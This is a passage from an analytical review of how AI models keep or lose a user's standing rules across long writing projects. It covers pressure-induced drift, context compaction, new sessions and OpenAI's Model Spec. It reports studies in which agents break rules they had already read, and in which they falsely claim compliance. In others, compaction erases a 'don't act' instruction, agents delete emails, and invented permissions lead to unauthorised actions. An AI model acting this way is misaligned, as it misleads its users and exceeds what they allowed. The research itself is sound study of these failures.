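Added complexity, a third possible explanation for the decline, doesn't necessarily make a model break the constraints. Every model's proposals became more complex under pressure, but GPT-5.4's adherence stayed level while its complexity score rose by about a point on a four-point scale. Longer proposals didn't explain the decline either, because the effect of pressure was the same after Kruthof adjusted for the number of words.

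### Why prohibitions held up

Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the 234 hard constraints into eight types. The models stretched or violated prohibitions least often, in 2.5 percent of checks, and limits on money or other resources most often, in 19.8 percent. This seems to contradict Gamage's finding that models stop following prohibitions over time but keep following requirements.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gamage tracked the same rules over 25 turns, whereas the DriftBench figures combine all four conditions and show how often each type of constraint was broken, not how quickly. Kruthof found no sign that pressure affected some types more than others, so DriftBench cannot settle whether models break prohibitions sooner. The categories are also debatable. "No counties with fewer than 10,000 residents" could be a prohibition or a numerical limit, and no human checked the classification.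 The figure for prohibitions covers only 25 hard constraints and leaves out the banned moves.

Mittal also found that prohibitions were the most robust kind of rule. When an arithmetic problem was added to the prompt, DeepSeek's compliance with a rule to end its response with a set phrase fell by 50 percentage points, but it avoided forbidden words as reliably as before. Mittal suggests that a model can apply a ban at every word it writes, whereas it has to retain the instruction about a closing phrase until the end. The individual figures are rough because there were only six prompts for each type of rule.

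What the user asks for may matter more than how the rule is worded. Requests for a more novel and convincing study push a model to add things, which makes it harder to stay within a budget but seldom requires a forbidden method. "Make this more vivid" puts direct pressure on R2, much as the request for a technical report did on Gamage's ban on bullet points. The bank-run historian should therefore take little reassurance from DriftBench's low failure rate for prohibitions.

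### The same gap in other experiments

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar failure in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It calls this failure a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct procedure but then fails to follow it.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put 12 open models in simulated workplaces where they could finish a task only by breaking a rule. A program, not a judge model, decided whether they had broken it. When the instructions pressed the models to finish, they broke 43.6 percent of the rules stated in an internal document, and in 98.3 percent of these cases the rule had already appeared on their screen. In a smaller sample, the models had first written the rule in their reasoning in 89 percent of cases.

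When the user stated the same rule directly, the agents broke it only 8.5 percent of the time. This suggests that a model is more likely to follow R1 to R4 if the historian puts them in a message than if they are left in an uploaded style guide. The comparison isn't exact, since the bank-run model can always finish a chapter without breaking a rule.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of patients. In 76 percent of runs, the agents read the instructions on when to get consent, but they still often acted without it. A model that missed a permission in one scenario usually missed it again when the researchers repeated the scenario. This suggests that a historian who finds one breach should look for the same breach elsewhere.

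Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, used logic problems whose answers a program can check exactly. The system kept a record of the constraints so far. After feedback had removed most contradictions from that record, 98 to 100 percent of the remaining errors were answers that broke an earlier commitment even though the record was consistent.

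The evidence on whether models hide their breaches is mixed. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models recommended suppliers for a company under a rule that favoured expensive certified ones. In 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning and then argued for the cheaper supplier anyway. In DriftBench, the models usually mentioned the constraint too, but claimed to have met it. The tasks may explain the difference, since a supplier's missing certificate is too obvious to deny, while a breach in a long proposal or chapter is easier to miss. Models also differ. In the sample that Lee and colleagues examined, one model falsely claimed compliance after 12 of 20 violations, and two others never did.

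Pressure may also change how a model describes a rule. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents rarely defied a constraint at once, but began to treat it as a negotiable guideline as obstacles accumulated. When the same obstacles came without urgency, they kept the constraint and explained why they could not finish. In a history, the equivalent would be a model that starts to describe R2 as a preference for restraint.

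A historian may also set rules for how the model works, such as checking each sentence against the minutes before handing over a chapter. The historian cannot tell from the finished text whether the model did this. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares what older models promised with logs of what they did. It reports that none of six models opened files one at a time in 60 sessions, but this is weak evidence because the prompt in those sessions only told them to "check these files". When the prompt forbade reading the files in batches, four models complied at least 90 percent of the time, Llama complied 10 percent of the time and GPT-4o never did. A single correction fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it, but Shin knew from the logs that a correction was needed. A historian with only the chapter and the model's assurance would have to compare the sentences with the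 minutes again.

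## What survives when a conversation is summarised or resumed?

The models in DriftBench could reproduce their brief because it was still in the conversation. Six weeks of work on a book may well fill the context window, and the software may then replace the early messages, including the one with R1 to R4, with a summary. The historian may also start a new chat.

### How compaction works

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe a procedure that most coding agents share.

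1. Before calling the model, the software checks whether the conversation has passed a set length. AWS's *Compaction*, a guide to running Claude on Amazon's cloud service, gives a default of 150,000 tokens. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sets its testing tool to 90 percent of the context window.
2. The software sends the conversation to a model, usually the one doing the work, and asks for a summary.
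3. It puts the summary in place of the messages. The system prompt stays.
4. Work continues from there. When the conversation gets too long again, the second summary covers the first summary and everything after it.

Developers can change most of this. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, they can request a summary at a moment they choose, let Anthropic's software decide when to summarise, or write their own summariser. On AWS, a developer's own instructions for the summary completely replace the default ones.

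The software usually keeps the full transcript but stops sending it to the model, partly because of the cost. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that having Claude Fable 5 turn 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes, so agents don't repeat this for every message. The historian may therefore be able to scroll up and read R2 when the model no longer has it.

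Most summaries are far shorter than that. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which compaction shortened conversations of about 100,000 tokens by an average factor of 182. The models' summaries averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens and were barely longer for longer conversations. R1 to R4 total roughly 60 tokens, so they would take up only a tenth of a 600-token summary.

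The model also has to choose what to keep before it sees the next request. One prompt in that experiment, from Anthropic's documentation, is a request for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention rules. A model could answer it well by listing only the finished chapters and the next one to write.

If the summary omits R2, the model can't look it up, because R2 was only ever in one message. But someone can fetch the minutes again from the archive and the chapters from their files.

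### What summaries leave out

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent and the software compacted the conversation at least once. A model listed 269 constraints that the users had set and that still applied, then judged whether someone with only the next summary would still know about each one.

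| Kind of constraint | Example | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Instruction on how to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Exclusion | Leave a certain part as it is | 36.8% |

Across all categories, the summaries dropped 19 percent. The sample is small and includes only 39 instructions on how to work. With a second judge model, the total loss was 24.5 percent and the two worst categories switched places, but feature requirements still survived best.

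Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that a rule about how to work is needed "only to continue correctly". An agent can also recover many feature requirements by reading the code it has already written.

A framework consists almost entirely of the two vulnerable kinds of rule: instructions on how to work (R1) and exclusions (R2 and R4). R3 might survive more often, because "tell each decision as steps" also describes the finished text. If a summary dropped each rule independently with a probability of 36 percent, all four would survive in about one case in six. Four rules in a numbered list probably survive or disappear together more often than independent rules would.

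*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also supports the point about files. An agent first solved each of 200 tasks in three out of three attempts. The researchers then had various models compact the history of one successful attempt to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from there. It succeeded 56.7 percent of the time on average, and 68.5 percent with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. On programming tasks, the success rate rose from 64 percent when compaction came early to 86 percent when it came late. On web searches, it fell from 53 to 35 percent. Late in a programming task, much of the work is already in files, whereas the results of a search exist mainly in the conversation. The bank-run chapters are also in files, but R1 to R4 exist mainly in the conversation.

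Repeated compaction can make the losses worse. Salle and colleagues also used ProgramBench, a test in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The first message forbids copying the original and using the internet, and requires an original implementation. Although the summariser was explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule is rarely restored.

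The mix of models probably explains part of this rise. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. At the lowest threshold, Claude compacted about five times per run and Codex about 28 times, so most of the late summaries came from models that had omitted more rules from the start. For the historian, the choice of model could matter as much as the number of compactions.

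### Why one study found 81 percent and another 17

In Salle and colleagues' real sessions, 81 percent of constraints survived. Wang and colleagues found that only 17 percent survived when they tested what they call side constraints, which restrict how the model may carry out a task without changing the task itself. They wrote 15 of these, such as "Reply in bullet points only, no paragraphs", added one to the first message of a long conversation, compacted the conversation, and had a judge model check whether the compacted version still contained the rule.

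The two studies counted different things. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements, which survive well and are not side constraints. It is fairer to compare the 17 percent with the real sessions' survival rate for exclusions and instructions on how to work, which was roughly 64 percent.

The methods of compaction also differed. The 17 percent is an average over eight set-ups, two of which don't write summaries. One of these keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual words, and both lost practically every rule. Most of the others used fairly small open models. The one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept about half of the rules on average across two prompts and three kinds of conversation. The real sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

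A rule's position in the conversation also affected whether it survived. In conversations with a lot of tool use, one open model kept 36 percent of rules from the first message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message before compaction. More rules survived in shorter conversations, with about 90 percent kept at 10,000 tokens in the best cases.

The type of conversation made an even larger difference. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent of the rules in research sessions and 6.7 percent in chats that the researchers had combined from many separate conversations.

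Wang and colleagues found that real constraints were lost as well as invented ones. Of 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software changes, the best method kept 28.6 percent.

The conditions of the bank-run project fall between those of the two studies. A strong model and a single subject would help R2 survive, but the historian stated it only once, at the start of a long conversation. In both studies, rules about how to work were among those that survived least often.

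Lasting rules are relatively easy to recognise. When Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message separately and add any such rules to a list, it caught more than 90 percent of them.

### A summary that loses R2

Suppose the software compacts the bank-run conversation after chapter eight. In chapter five, the historian had written, "In this chapter you can suggest motives." An invented summary might look like this:

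> Goal: a twelve-chapter history of the run on the savings bank.
>
> Constraints and preferences: sober, factual tone; stay close to the sources; tell decisions step by step; motives may be suggested.
>
> Done: chapters 1 to 8, saved as files. The cashier posted the five-pound limit at eleven on Tuesday. By noon the queue reached the corn exchange.
>
> Next: chapter 9, in which the directors, who have lost confidence in the bank, vote to close it.

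This summary is useful, and a historian who skimmed it might approve it. It includes the chapters, the times and the queue. It keeps R3 and most of R1 but omits R4.

All that remains of R2 is "sober, factual tone". This sounds similar to the rule, but a writer could follow it and still state that the directors had lost their nerve. Wang and colleagues instructed their judge model to count a rule as lost if the summary contained only something vaguely like it.

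A summary could also damage R2 by keeping the ban but losing the exception for recorded words. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) argues that compression discards fine distinctions and exceptions to rules first. The model might then cut the baker's remark that he "feared for every penny", which is the best evidence of fear in the book.

The permission to suggest motives was for chapter five only. Chu (2026) studied summaries that include permissions or restrictions nobody had given, in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* Small open models worked on invented office and programming tasks, and two AI readers checked their summaries against a record of what was allowed. In the main test on new tasks, the readers confirmed an unsupported permission in 0.1 percent of one model's summaries and 1.3 percent of another's. They confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2 and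 2.4 percent, respectively. In an earlier set of nine false permissions, eight either extended approval for deleting one record to others or treated a pending request as approved.

These errors are rare, but they can lead to unauthorised actions. When Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral filler, the number of runs with such actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120. In a later set, it fell only from 17 to 11 out of 48.

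The last line of the bank-run summary contains a different mistake. In it, the directors "have lost confidence in the bank", but the minutes record no reason for the vote. The model may have considered this a possibility while drafting chapter eight. Chen and colleagues found that summaries can turn tentative evidence into settled conclusions, and that agents then tend to stop work too early. Here, the model would start chapter nine with a motive that looks like an established fact.

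### Does losing a rule lead to breaking it?

A model could lose R2 and still happen to follow it. Salle and colleagues checked whether agents broke rules more often after a summary had dropped them. In ProgramBench, agents broke a dropped rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 percent) and a surviving one in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 percent). In the real sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again and 26 of the 137 surviving ones. Both differences could be due to chance, and the researchers don't claim that dropping a rule causes violations. The gap was wider for instructions on how to work, where agents violated 4 of 7 dropped instructions and 3 of 19 surviving ones, but seven cases are too few to support a conclusion.

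An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. When the researchers used the same summaries but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the reminder was the only difference between the two conditions.

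The results may differ because the rules forbade different things. Deleting junk mail is the obvious next step in tidying an inbox, so the agent needed the instruction not to do it. Supplying a motive is just as obvious a step in writing a chapter about an unexplained vote. A ban matters much less if the model would rarely do the forbidden thing anyway.

Adherence to a rule can decay even when the whole conversation is kept, so compaction isn't always worse. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions that had one answer compatible with the rule and one that broke it. In the conversations with tool use, gpt-oss-120b chose the compatible answer 46 percent of the time without any rule, 65 percent when the rule was at the start of the full conversation, and about 98 percent when the rule came straight after a summary. These were simple rules and two-way choices, but a summary followed by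 R1 to R4 in full might well work better than the original 100,000 tokens.

### Keeping to a settled direction

The historian and the model also settle many questions that the four rules don't cover. In chapter two, for example, the model may work out that "refused" is acceptable only if a source records a request. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied what happens to a decision like this when compaction happens before the agent acts on it.

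Their case came from a real programming session. The user, played by another model, complained that text copied from a terminal contained unwanted line breaks. The agent, which used the open model Qwen3.8-27B, decided to intercept the program's copy function and clean up the text there. The software compacted the conversation before the agent had written any of the code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its original approach was impossible.

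Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before compaction, changing only what happened to the history. A run counted as keeping the direction if the agent's finished code intercepted the copy function.

| Treatment of the history | Runs that kept the direction |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Default summary, written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| Digest made by a program | 12 of 35 |
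| The researchers' own tool, which keeps the agent's prose verbatim | 24 of 35 |
| The same tool without its guidance to the agent | 20 of 35 |
| The same tool without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |

Besides preserving prose, the researchers' tool keeps every user message, tells the agent what is missing, and lets it search the full record. The last two rows suggest that neither the guidance nor access to the earlier reasoning explains most of the advantage, although the test of the guidance could have missed a moderate effect.

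The contrast was larger with a commercial model, GPT-6.1 Terra. It kept the direction in 14 of 20 runs with the tool, even without access to earlier reasoning, and in none of 20 with the default summary. All 20 default summaries described the unfinished work as a completed investigation, and 16 included the conclusion that there was no supported way to intercept the copy function.

Woolford and Suzuki think a decision can survive compaction through two "carriers", one of which is an explicit statement of the decision. The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which none of the compaction methods kept in the new context, but the researchers' full tool could retrieve it on request. Six runs recovered the plan this way, and all five that did so early kept the direction.

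A decision can also survive through what the agent visibly wrote and did next. Just after forming its plan, the agent had written that it would check how an extension connects to the program's interface, and had searched the relevant files. That sentence makes sense only if the plan is feasible. In the 70 runs without access to earlier reasoning, 28 agents quoted or paraphrased the sentence, and 21 of them kept the direction, compared with 19 of the other 42. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, so it doesn't prove that the sentence caused the difference.

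In most runs that lost the direction, the agent reopened a doubt it had already resolved and settled it the other way. Some agents working from the default summary also mistook its conclusions for their own findings. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" a claim that appeared only in the summary. A historian's model could similarly treat the directors' loss of confidence as something it had read in the minutes.

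The two carriers would not protect all four rules equally. R3 can be recognised from the steps visible in the earlier chapters, but R2 is a prohibition and leaves no such evidence, so it depends much more on its explicit statement. The interpretation of "refused" is even easier to lose, because the model may never have written it down outside its reasoning.

All of this comes from a single case, which the researchers chose because compaction had gone wrong, so it can't show how often that happens. They found only a handful of similar examples, which were less clear. They also designed the tool that did best. The direction was the agent's own choice, whereas R2 is an instruction from the user. A workaround also isn't necessarily bad work. The experiment is good evidence that the form of the record can change what a model does next, but its percentages are a poor guide to other projects.

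### Opening a new session

A new session starts without even a summary of the old conversation, unless the software loads one or the user pastes it in.

Anthropic's *context window*, a page of the Claude Code documentation, lists what loads before the user types anything, including an instruction file called CLAUDE.md (or AGENTS.md in its place) and "auto memory", the notes Claude keeps between sessions. R1 to R4 load word for word in every new session if the historian puts them in the project's main instruction file. Anthropic also advises users to put any rule that must survive compaction in that file.

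Claude Code loads instructions from a subfolder, or rules tied to particular files, only when Claude reads or changes a matching file. Compaction replaces them with a summary, along with the rest of the conversation. If the historian ties R2 to the folder that contains the chapters, Claude might compose chapter nine from the summary after a compaction and load R2 only when it saves the text.

The chapters' text may not be restored either. After compaction, Claude Code rereads up to five recently changed files, but it replaces any file over 5,000 tokens with a reference to its location, and every full chapter of the book would exceed that limit. Until Claude reopened a chapter, it would have neither the chapters' text nor the visible steps that might have reminded it of R3.

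Memory notes are less dependable than an instruction file because the model usually decides what to write in them. UK AISI's tool can warn a model to save important content to memory before compaction, but R2 will be saved only if the model treats it as important. Memory can also introduce errors. Chu cites a 2026 study by Cerruti and colleagues in which models writing memory notes gave false authority to requests that nobody had approved, and other models then acted on those requests. Chu also cites a 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues in which recording who had authorised what sharply reduced unauthorised actions. Both studies concern permissions to act, so they are only indirect evidence about rules for writing history.

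Loading a rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Woolford and Suzuki's collection of user complaints includes one from July 2025 that Claude Code ignored CLAUDE.md after compaction. In the simulated workplaces described earlier, agents broke rules from an internal document far more often than rules that the user stated directly.

An instruction file can also be out of date. Suppose the historian revises R2 in conversation in week four to allow "refused" where a source records the request. If nobody updates the file, the week-five session will start from the original wording, and the model may resume removing the word from sentences where it is now allowed.

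## Does an agreement with the user bind the model, and when should it depart from it?

A human co-author who had talked through the word "refused" in week four would not need an updated file to keep using it in week five. People keep small agreements like this all the time, mostly without writing them down, and psychologists have used simple picture games to study how they do it.

### How two people settle on a name

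In a typical game, two players see the same tangrams, abstract figures built from triangles and other plain shapes. One describes a figure and the other has to pick it out. The first description tends to be long, perhaps "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur", but a few rounds later it is just "the dinosaur". In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this kind of agreement a conceptual pact. Ueno (2026) explains in *Private Etymology* that a pact is temporary and open to revision, but listeners may have trouble when a partner unexpectedly changes an established term.

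People usually keep using an agreed name even when a vaguer one would do, though not necessarily with a new partner. According to research summarised in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025), they drop the name without discussing it if the purpose of the conversation changes. Two human authors who turned from the bank-run book to a children's pamphlet might both stop using R3 without mentioning it.

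Ji and colleagues also tested whether a pact extends to things the partners never discussed. In 151 pairs, each person described 20 shapes alone, played the game with 10 other shapes, and then described the first 20 again. Partners' descriptions of the first 20 became slightly more alike (an effect of 0.03 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1), and wording carried over more readily to shapes that resembled a discussed one. By analogy, co-authors who had agreed on how to use "refused" would probably treat "declined" the same way.

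### Models with models, and models with people

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. Each pair described the same ten figures five times. The players took turns describing and choosing, and learned after every round whether the choice was right.

| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per message at the end |
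|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

The researchers also measured overlap between two descriptions of a figure. This is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both. "Leaping dancer" and "dancer with diamond head" share one word out of five, so their overlap is 0.2. Between human partners, overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43, but in mixed pairs it reached only 0.3. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 described geometry and often failed to adopt a short name its human partner proposed. With a human partner, GPT-5 stayed no closer to a description that had just worked than to one that had failed.

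In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies and keep its messages very short. It then wrote about as briefly as people do and began reusing successful descriptions, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 were still less accurate than human pairs and had fewer words in common. Yet 59 percent of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12 percent under the original prompt. So a model can seem like a cooperative partner even when it and its partner have agreed on very little.

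Paired copies of GPT-5 learned something by playing, but they may not have formed a pact. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 GPT-5 pairs with 42 human pairs in a similar game. The human pairs needed 3.93 messages per correct guess in the first 20 rounds and 2.56 over the whole session. The GPT-5 pairs needed 2.03 throughout, but their messages were about eight times as long as the humans'. People coined labels like "the batman", while GPT-5 wrote of a "three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

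As a control, the researchers combined rounds from different pairs to make artificial pairs, whose two speakers had described the same shape at a similar stage but had never played together. Among people, the odds that a message contained shared wording were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. Among GPT-5 pairs, about 98 percent of messages contained shared wording, whether the pair was real or artificial. Messages that long will nearly always share some wording, so this measure could not easily detect a pact. Still, the result suggests that one copy of GPT-5 could have taken over another's game with little loss.

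The historian and the model are a mixed pair. They have R1 to R4 in writing, so they need a pact only for what the rules leave open, such as the meaning of "refused". Two people can drop a pact without saying so because both usually see what the new situation calls for. If a person and a model lack that common ground, as the mixed pairs seem to, a silent change that would be harmless between two human authors is risky here. This argument is by analogy from games about pictures, and the experiments used only one model.

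Ueno suggests that software should record who proposed each shared expression, whether the other side accepted it, and when the pair revised or retired it. In a prototype that manages symbols on an Apple Watch, a language model classifies evidence from the conversation, but ordinary code decides whether a recorded meaning may change. The model's own proposal can't alter the agreement. Nobody has tested this over a long collaboration, but the same principle would suit R2. The model could propose a change, and only the historian could adopt it.

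### What OpenAI lets a user settle

No one can hold a model to a promise, so whether R1 to R4 bind it depends largely on how its developer trains it to treat a user's instructions. Anthropic guides its models with written principles it calls a constitution. OpenAI sets out its intentions in the Model Spec, which it last revised on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

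The Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's release notes list the order it adopted in September 2025 as root, system, developer, user, guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override a root rule, but users and developers can override guidelines, which made up most of the Spec in February 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. A model's habit of supplying motives ranks no higher than a guideline, so R2 overrides it.

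However, the historian's rules would not override a publisher's. If the historian works in an app whose publisher has asked for "warm, accessible storytelling" in hidden instructions, those instructions take precedence over R2 wherever the two conflict, because they come from the developer.

The October revision keeps this division of labour. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The revision also removes most of the detailed style guidance, according to OpenAI's note in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. An agreed framework therefore has fewer written style rules to conflict with.

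OpenAI's clearest statement about how long an instruction lasts concerns translation, a much simpler case than a framework. When it improved ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it told users that they could ask for translation once and the model would continue "until you tell it to stop or switch". By the same logic, R2 applies until the historian withdraws it. But the October revision tells models to use conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. If the historian has asked for livelier prose several times, a model could take those requests as a sign that R2 matters less than it did.

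The ranking of messages from the same user partly guards against that reading. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarises the order as explicit instructions before implicit ones, then later instructions before earlier ones. R2 is explicit, while "make chapter nine more gripping" at most implies permission to describe feelings, so R2 prevails despite being weeks older. OpenAI has since updated these rules, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

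According to Newsroom America's summary, honesty includes being truthful about what the model does and what it is uncertain about. A false "R2: observed" at the end of a chapter fails this standard.

What honesty requires is less clear when the framework itself is in doubt. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A rule such as R2 is a choice, so it can't be false, but a rule can contain a premise that is. R3 assumes that the directors decided things in steps that somebody could record. If a guest's letter shows that they settled the matter over dinner, the model should tell the historian. It should not keep pressing for a different kind of history, since the February 2025 version also warned against steering users with an agenda.

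OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A conflict between R2 and R4 would be a difficult case.

### Following a change of plan

A model that treats the user's rules as binding also has to notice when the user changes them. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, took tasks with checkable answers and spread each one over a conversation that ended with the original task. A simulated user could add a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task (booking a table instead of finding a restaurant). The table shows the percentage of GPT-5.5's final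 answers that were correct.

| Changes during the conversation | School mathematics | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 |
| Two details added | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71.0 |

The database figures come from only 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Switching tasks reduced performance the most in both columns. When asked after each turn what the user currently wanted, GPT-5.1 was right 96 percent of the time in conversations with two revised details and 82 percent in those with two task switches.

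A model can also fail to carry out a request even when it has the full, current version. When the researchers restated the complete current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with task switches rose from 65 to 75 percent, still short of 80. On these figures, losing track of the request accounts for about two thirds of the 15-point loss. The rest presumably comes from material that earlier requests left in the conversation.

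If the historian amends R2 to allow "refused", that resembles a revised detail, which a good model should handle. A request for a museum panel about the bank is more like a switch of task. Only some rules should carry over, and the historian may not say which. In the experiment, a phrase such as "Now let's think about this" announced each switch, and it was always clear which details still applied. The historian's request to "make it more gripping" contains no such signal, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would keep to a framework.

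### Keep the rule, object to it or override it

The best argument for keeping R2 until the historian changes it is that it is meant to constrain the model's own judgement. A model that makes exceptions whenever they seem reasonable will make most of them where the rule is needed, as in the chapter about the unexplained vote. The historian's name is also on the book. If the model can break the rule whenever it finds a good reason, the historian has to check every sentence for exceptions the model didn't mention, and can't tell from the text whether the model made a considered exception or drifted from the rule.

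But the historian wrote R1 to R4 on the first day, before reading most of the records. If the model never checks whether they still fit, it may apply a rule in a chapter where that rule defeats the historian's purpose in writing it.

The model can avoid this by objecting openly and then doing what the historian decides. The historian learns about the problem and keeps control of the book. This approach fits the principle for agents that OpenAI added in September 2025, which compares the model to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. It also suits a human and a model working together, since they can't count on seeing the same reason for a change.

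Open renegotiation interrupts the work. A model that objects to R2 in every chapter could wear the historian down until they agree to its default, so it should raise each problem once and accept the answer. A bigger obstacle is that models hardly ever renegotiate openly, as DriftBench showed.

Neither policy protects anyone outside the conversation. The historian can't consent on behalf of readers, and a developer is responsible for what its model writes for everyone. These are reasons to let some of the developer's rules override what the user says. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec tells models to obey users and developers except for specific categories of instruction that require a refusal or a safer reply, such as requests for help carrying out a violent act.

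Reani and colleagues argue that such overrides need different justifications depending on what they do. Besides the cold and sarcastic personas, they tested one that told the model to be unethical and psychologically harmful. Gemini-2.5-Flash complied every time. DeepSeek-V3 produced blocks or errors in all 100 trials, and GPT-4o-mini refused or replaced the content in all 100. The researchers call such blocking "safety gating" and consider it plausibly protective. They also find it understandable that models soften sarcasm.

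Reani and colleagues object to what they call "affective default lock-in", in which a model told to be cold gradually becomes warmer. Someone who wants a detached tone from a financial or medical assistant is harming nobody, and warmth can itself lead people to trust a system too much, so a developer can't justify enforced warmth as a way to prevent harm. They want developers to separate fixed safety rules from defaults that users may contest, and to provide lasting ways to opt out of those defaults.

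"Lock-in" is too strong a word for a persona that kept most of its distance from the default over 100 turns. We also can't tell from the measurements whether any developer chose the warmth. A default can even arise against the developer's own rules. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering after OpenAI added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, even though the company's Spec discouraged such flattery.

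That history weakens the case for letting such a default override a user. A default that nobody chose, or that the developer disowns, has no authority to override R2. A commercial motive would not justify the override either, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states an intention to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The argument for safety gating doesn't apply to R2, because a historian's ban on unsourced feelings poses no safety risk.

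### A loaded question about cotton

In *How Do We Talk about LLMs?* (September 2026), Jim Clifford, a historian at the University of Saskatchewan, gives an example of an open objection. He asked six models how "the ratcheting up of violence on cotton plantations" had helped to modernise the American economy. The question assumes that the violence did help, an argument associated with the historian Edward Baptist.

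Most of the models answered as if this were settled. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the amount of cotton an enslaved person picked per day rose about 400 percent between 1800 and 1860, and attributed the whole increase to violence and coercion. Claude Fable 5.1 first questioned the premise. It traced the claim to Baptist's 2014 book, wrote that historians still dispute it, and described the challenge from Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode.

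This was a single prompt, and Clifford had not agreed on a framework with any of the models. A closer test would have a model agree to write a book from within Baptist's interpretation, then ask it the same question in week five. An objection at the outset would be useful to the author, but repeating it at the start of every chapter would be a failure to follow the agreement.

Clifford's other example is closer to a working collaboration. Clifford has argued that a water famine helps explain why the Labour Group won the 1898 election in West Ham, now part of London. Fable, which had access to Clifford's book, pointed out that the Progressives had campaigned for public control of gas and water and won the London County Council five months before the famine began. A sceptic could therefore say that West Ham was following a London-wide trend. Clifford kept the argument but became more precise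 about what the famine could explain.

Without the book, the same model had given a fluent account of the election that left out the famine. It also guessed that flooding might have played a part, when the real problem was drought. So a model's objection can be confident and wrong, which is a good reason to leave the decision with the historian.

### A letter that the rules exclude

Suppose in week five the historian finds a letter that a director wrote eleven years after the bank closed: "We shut on the Friday so that the auditor should not see the loan book." R2 allows the motive, because it appears in someone's recorded words. R4 excludes it from chapter nine, because nobody at Friday's meeting could know what the director would later write. He presumably knew his own reason at the time, but the letter, which is the only evidence for it, did not yet exist.

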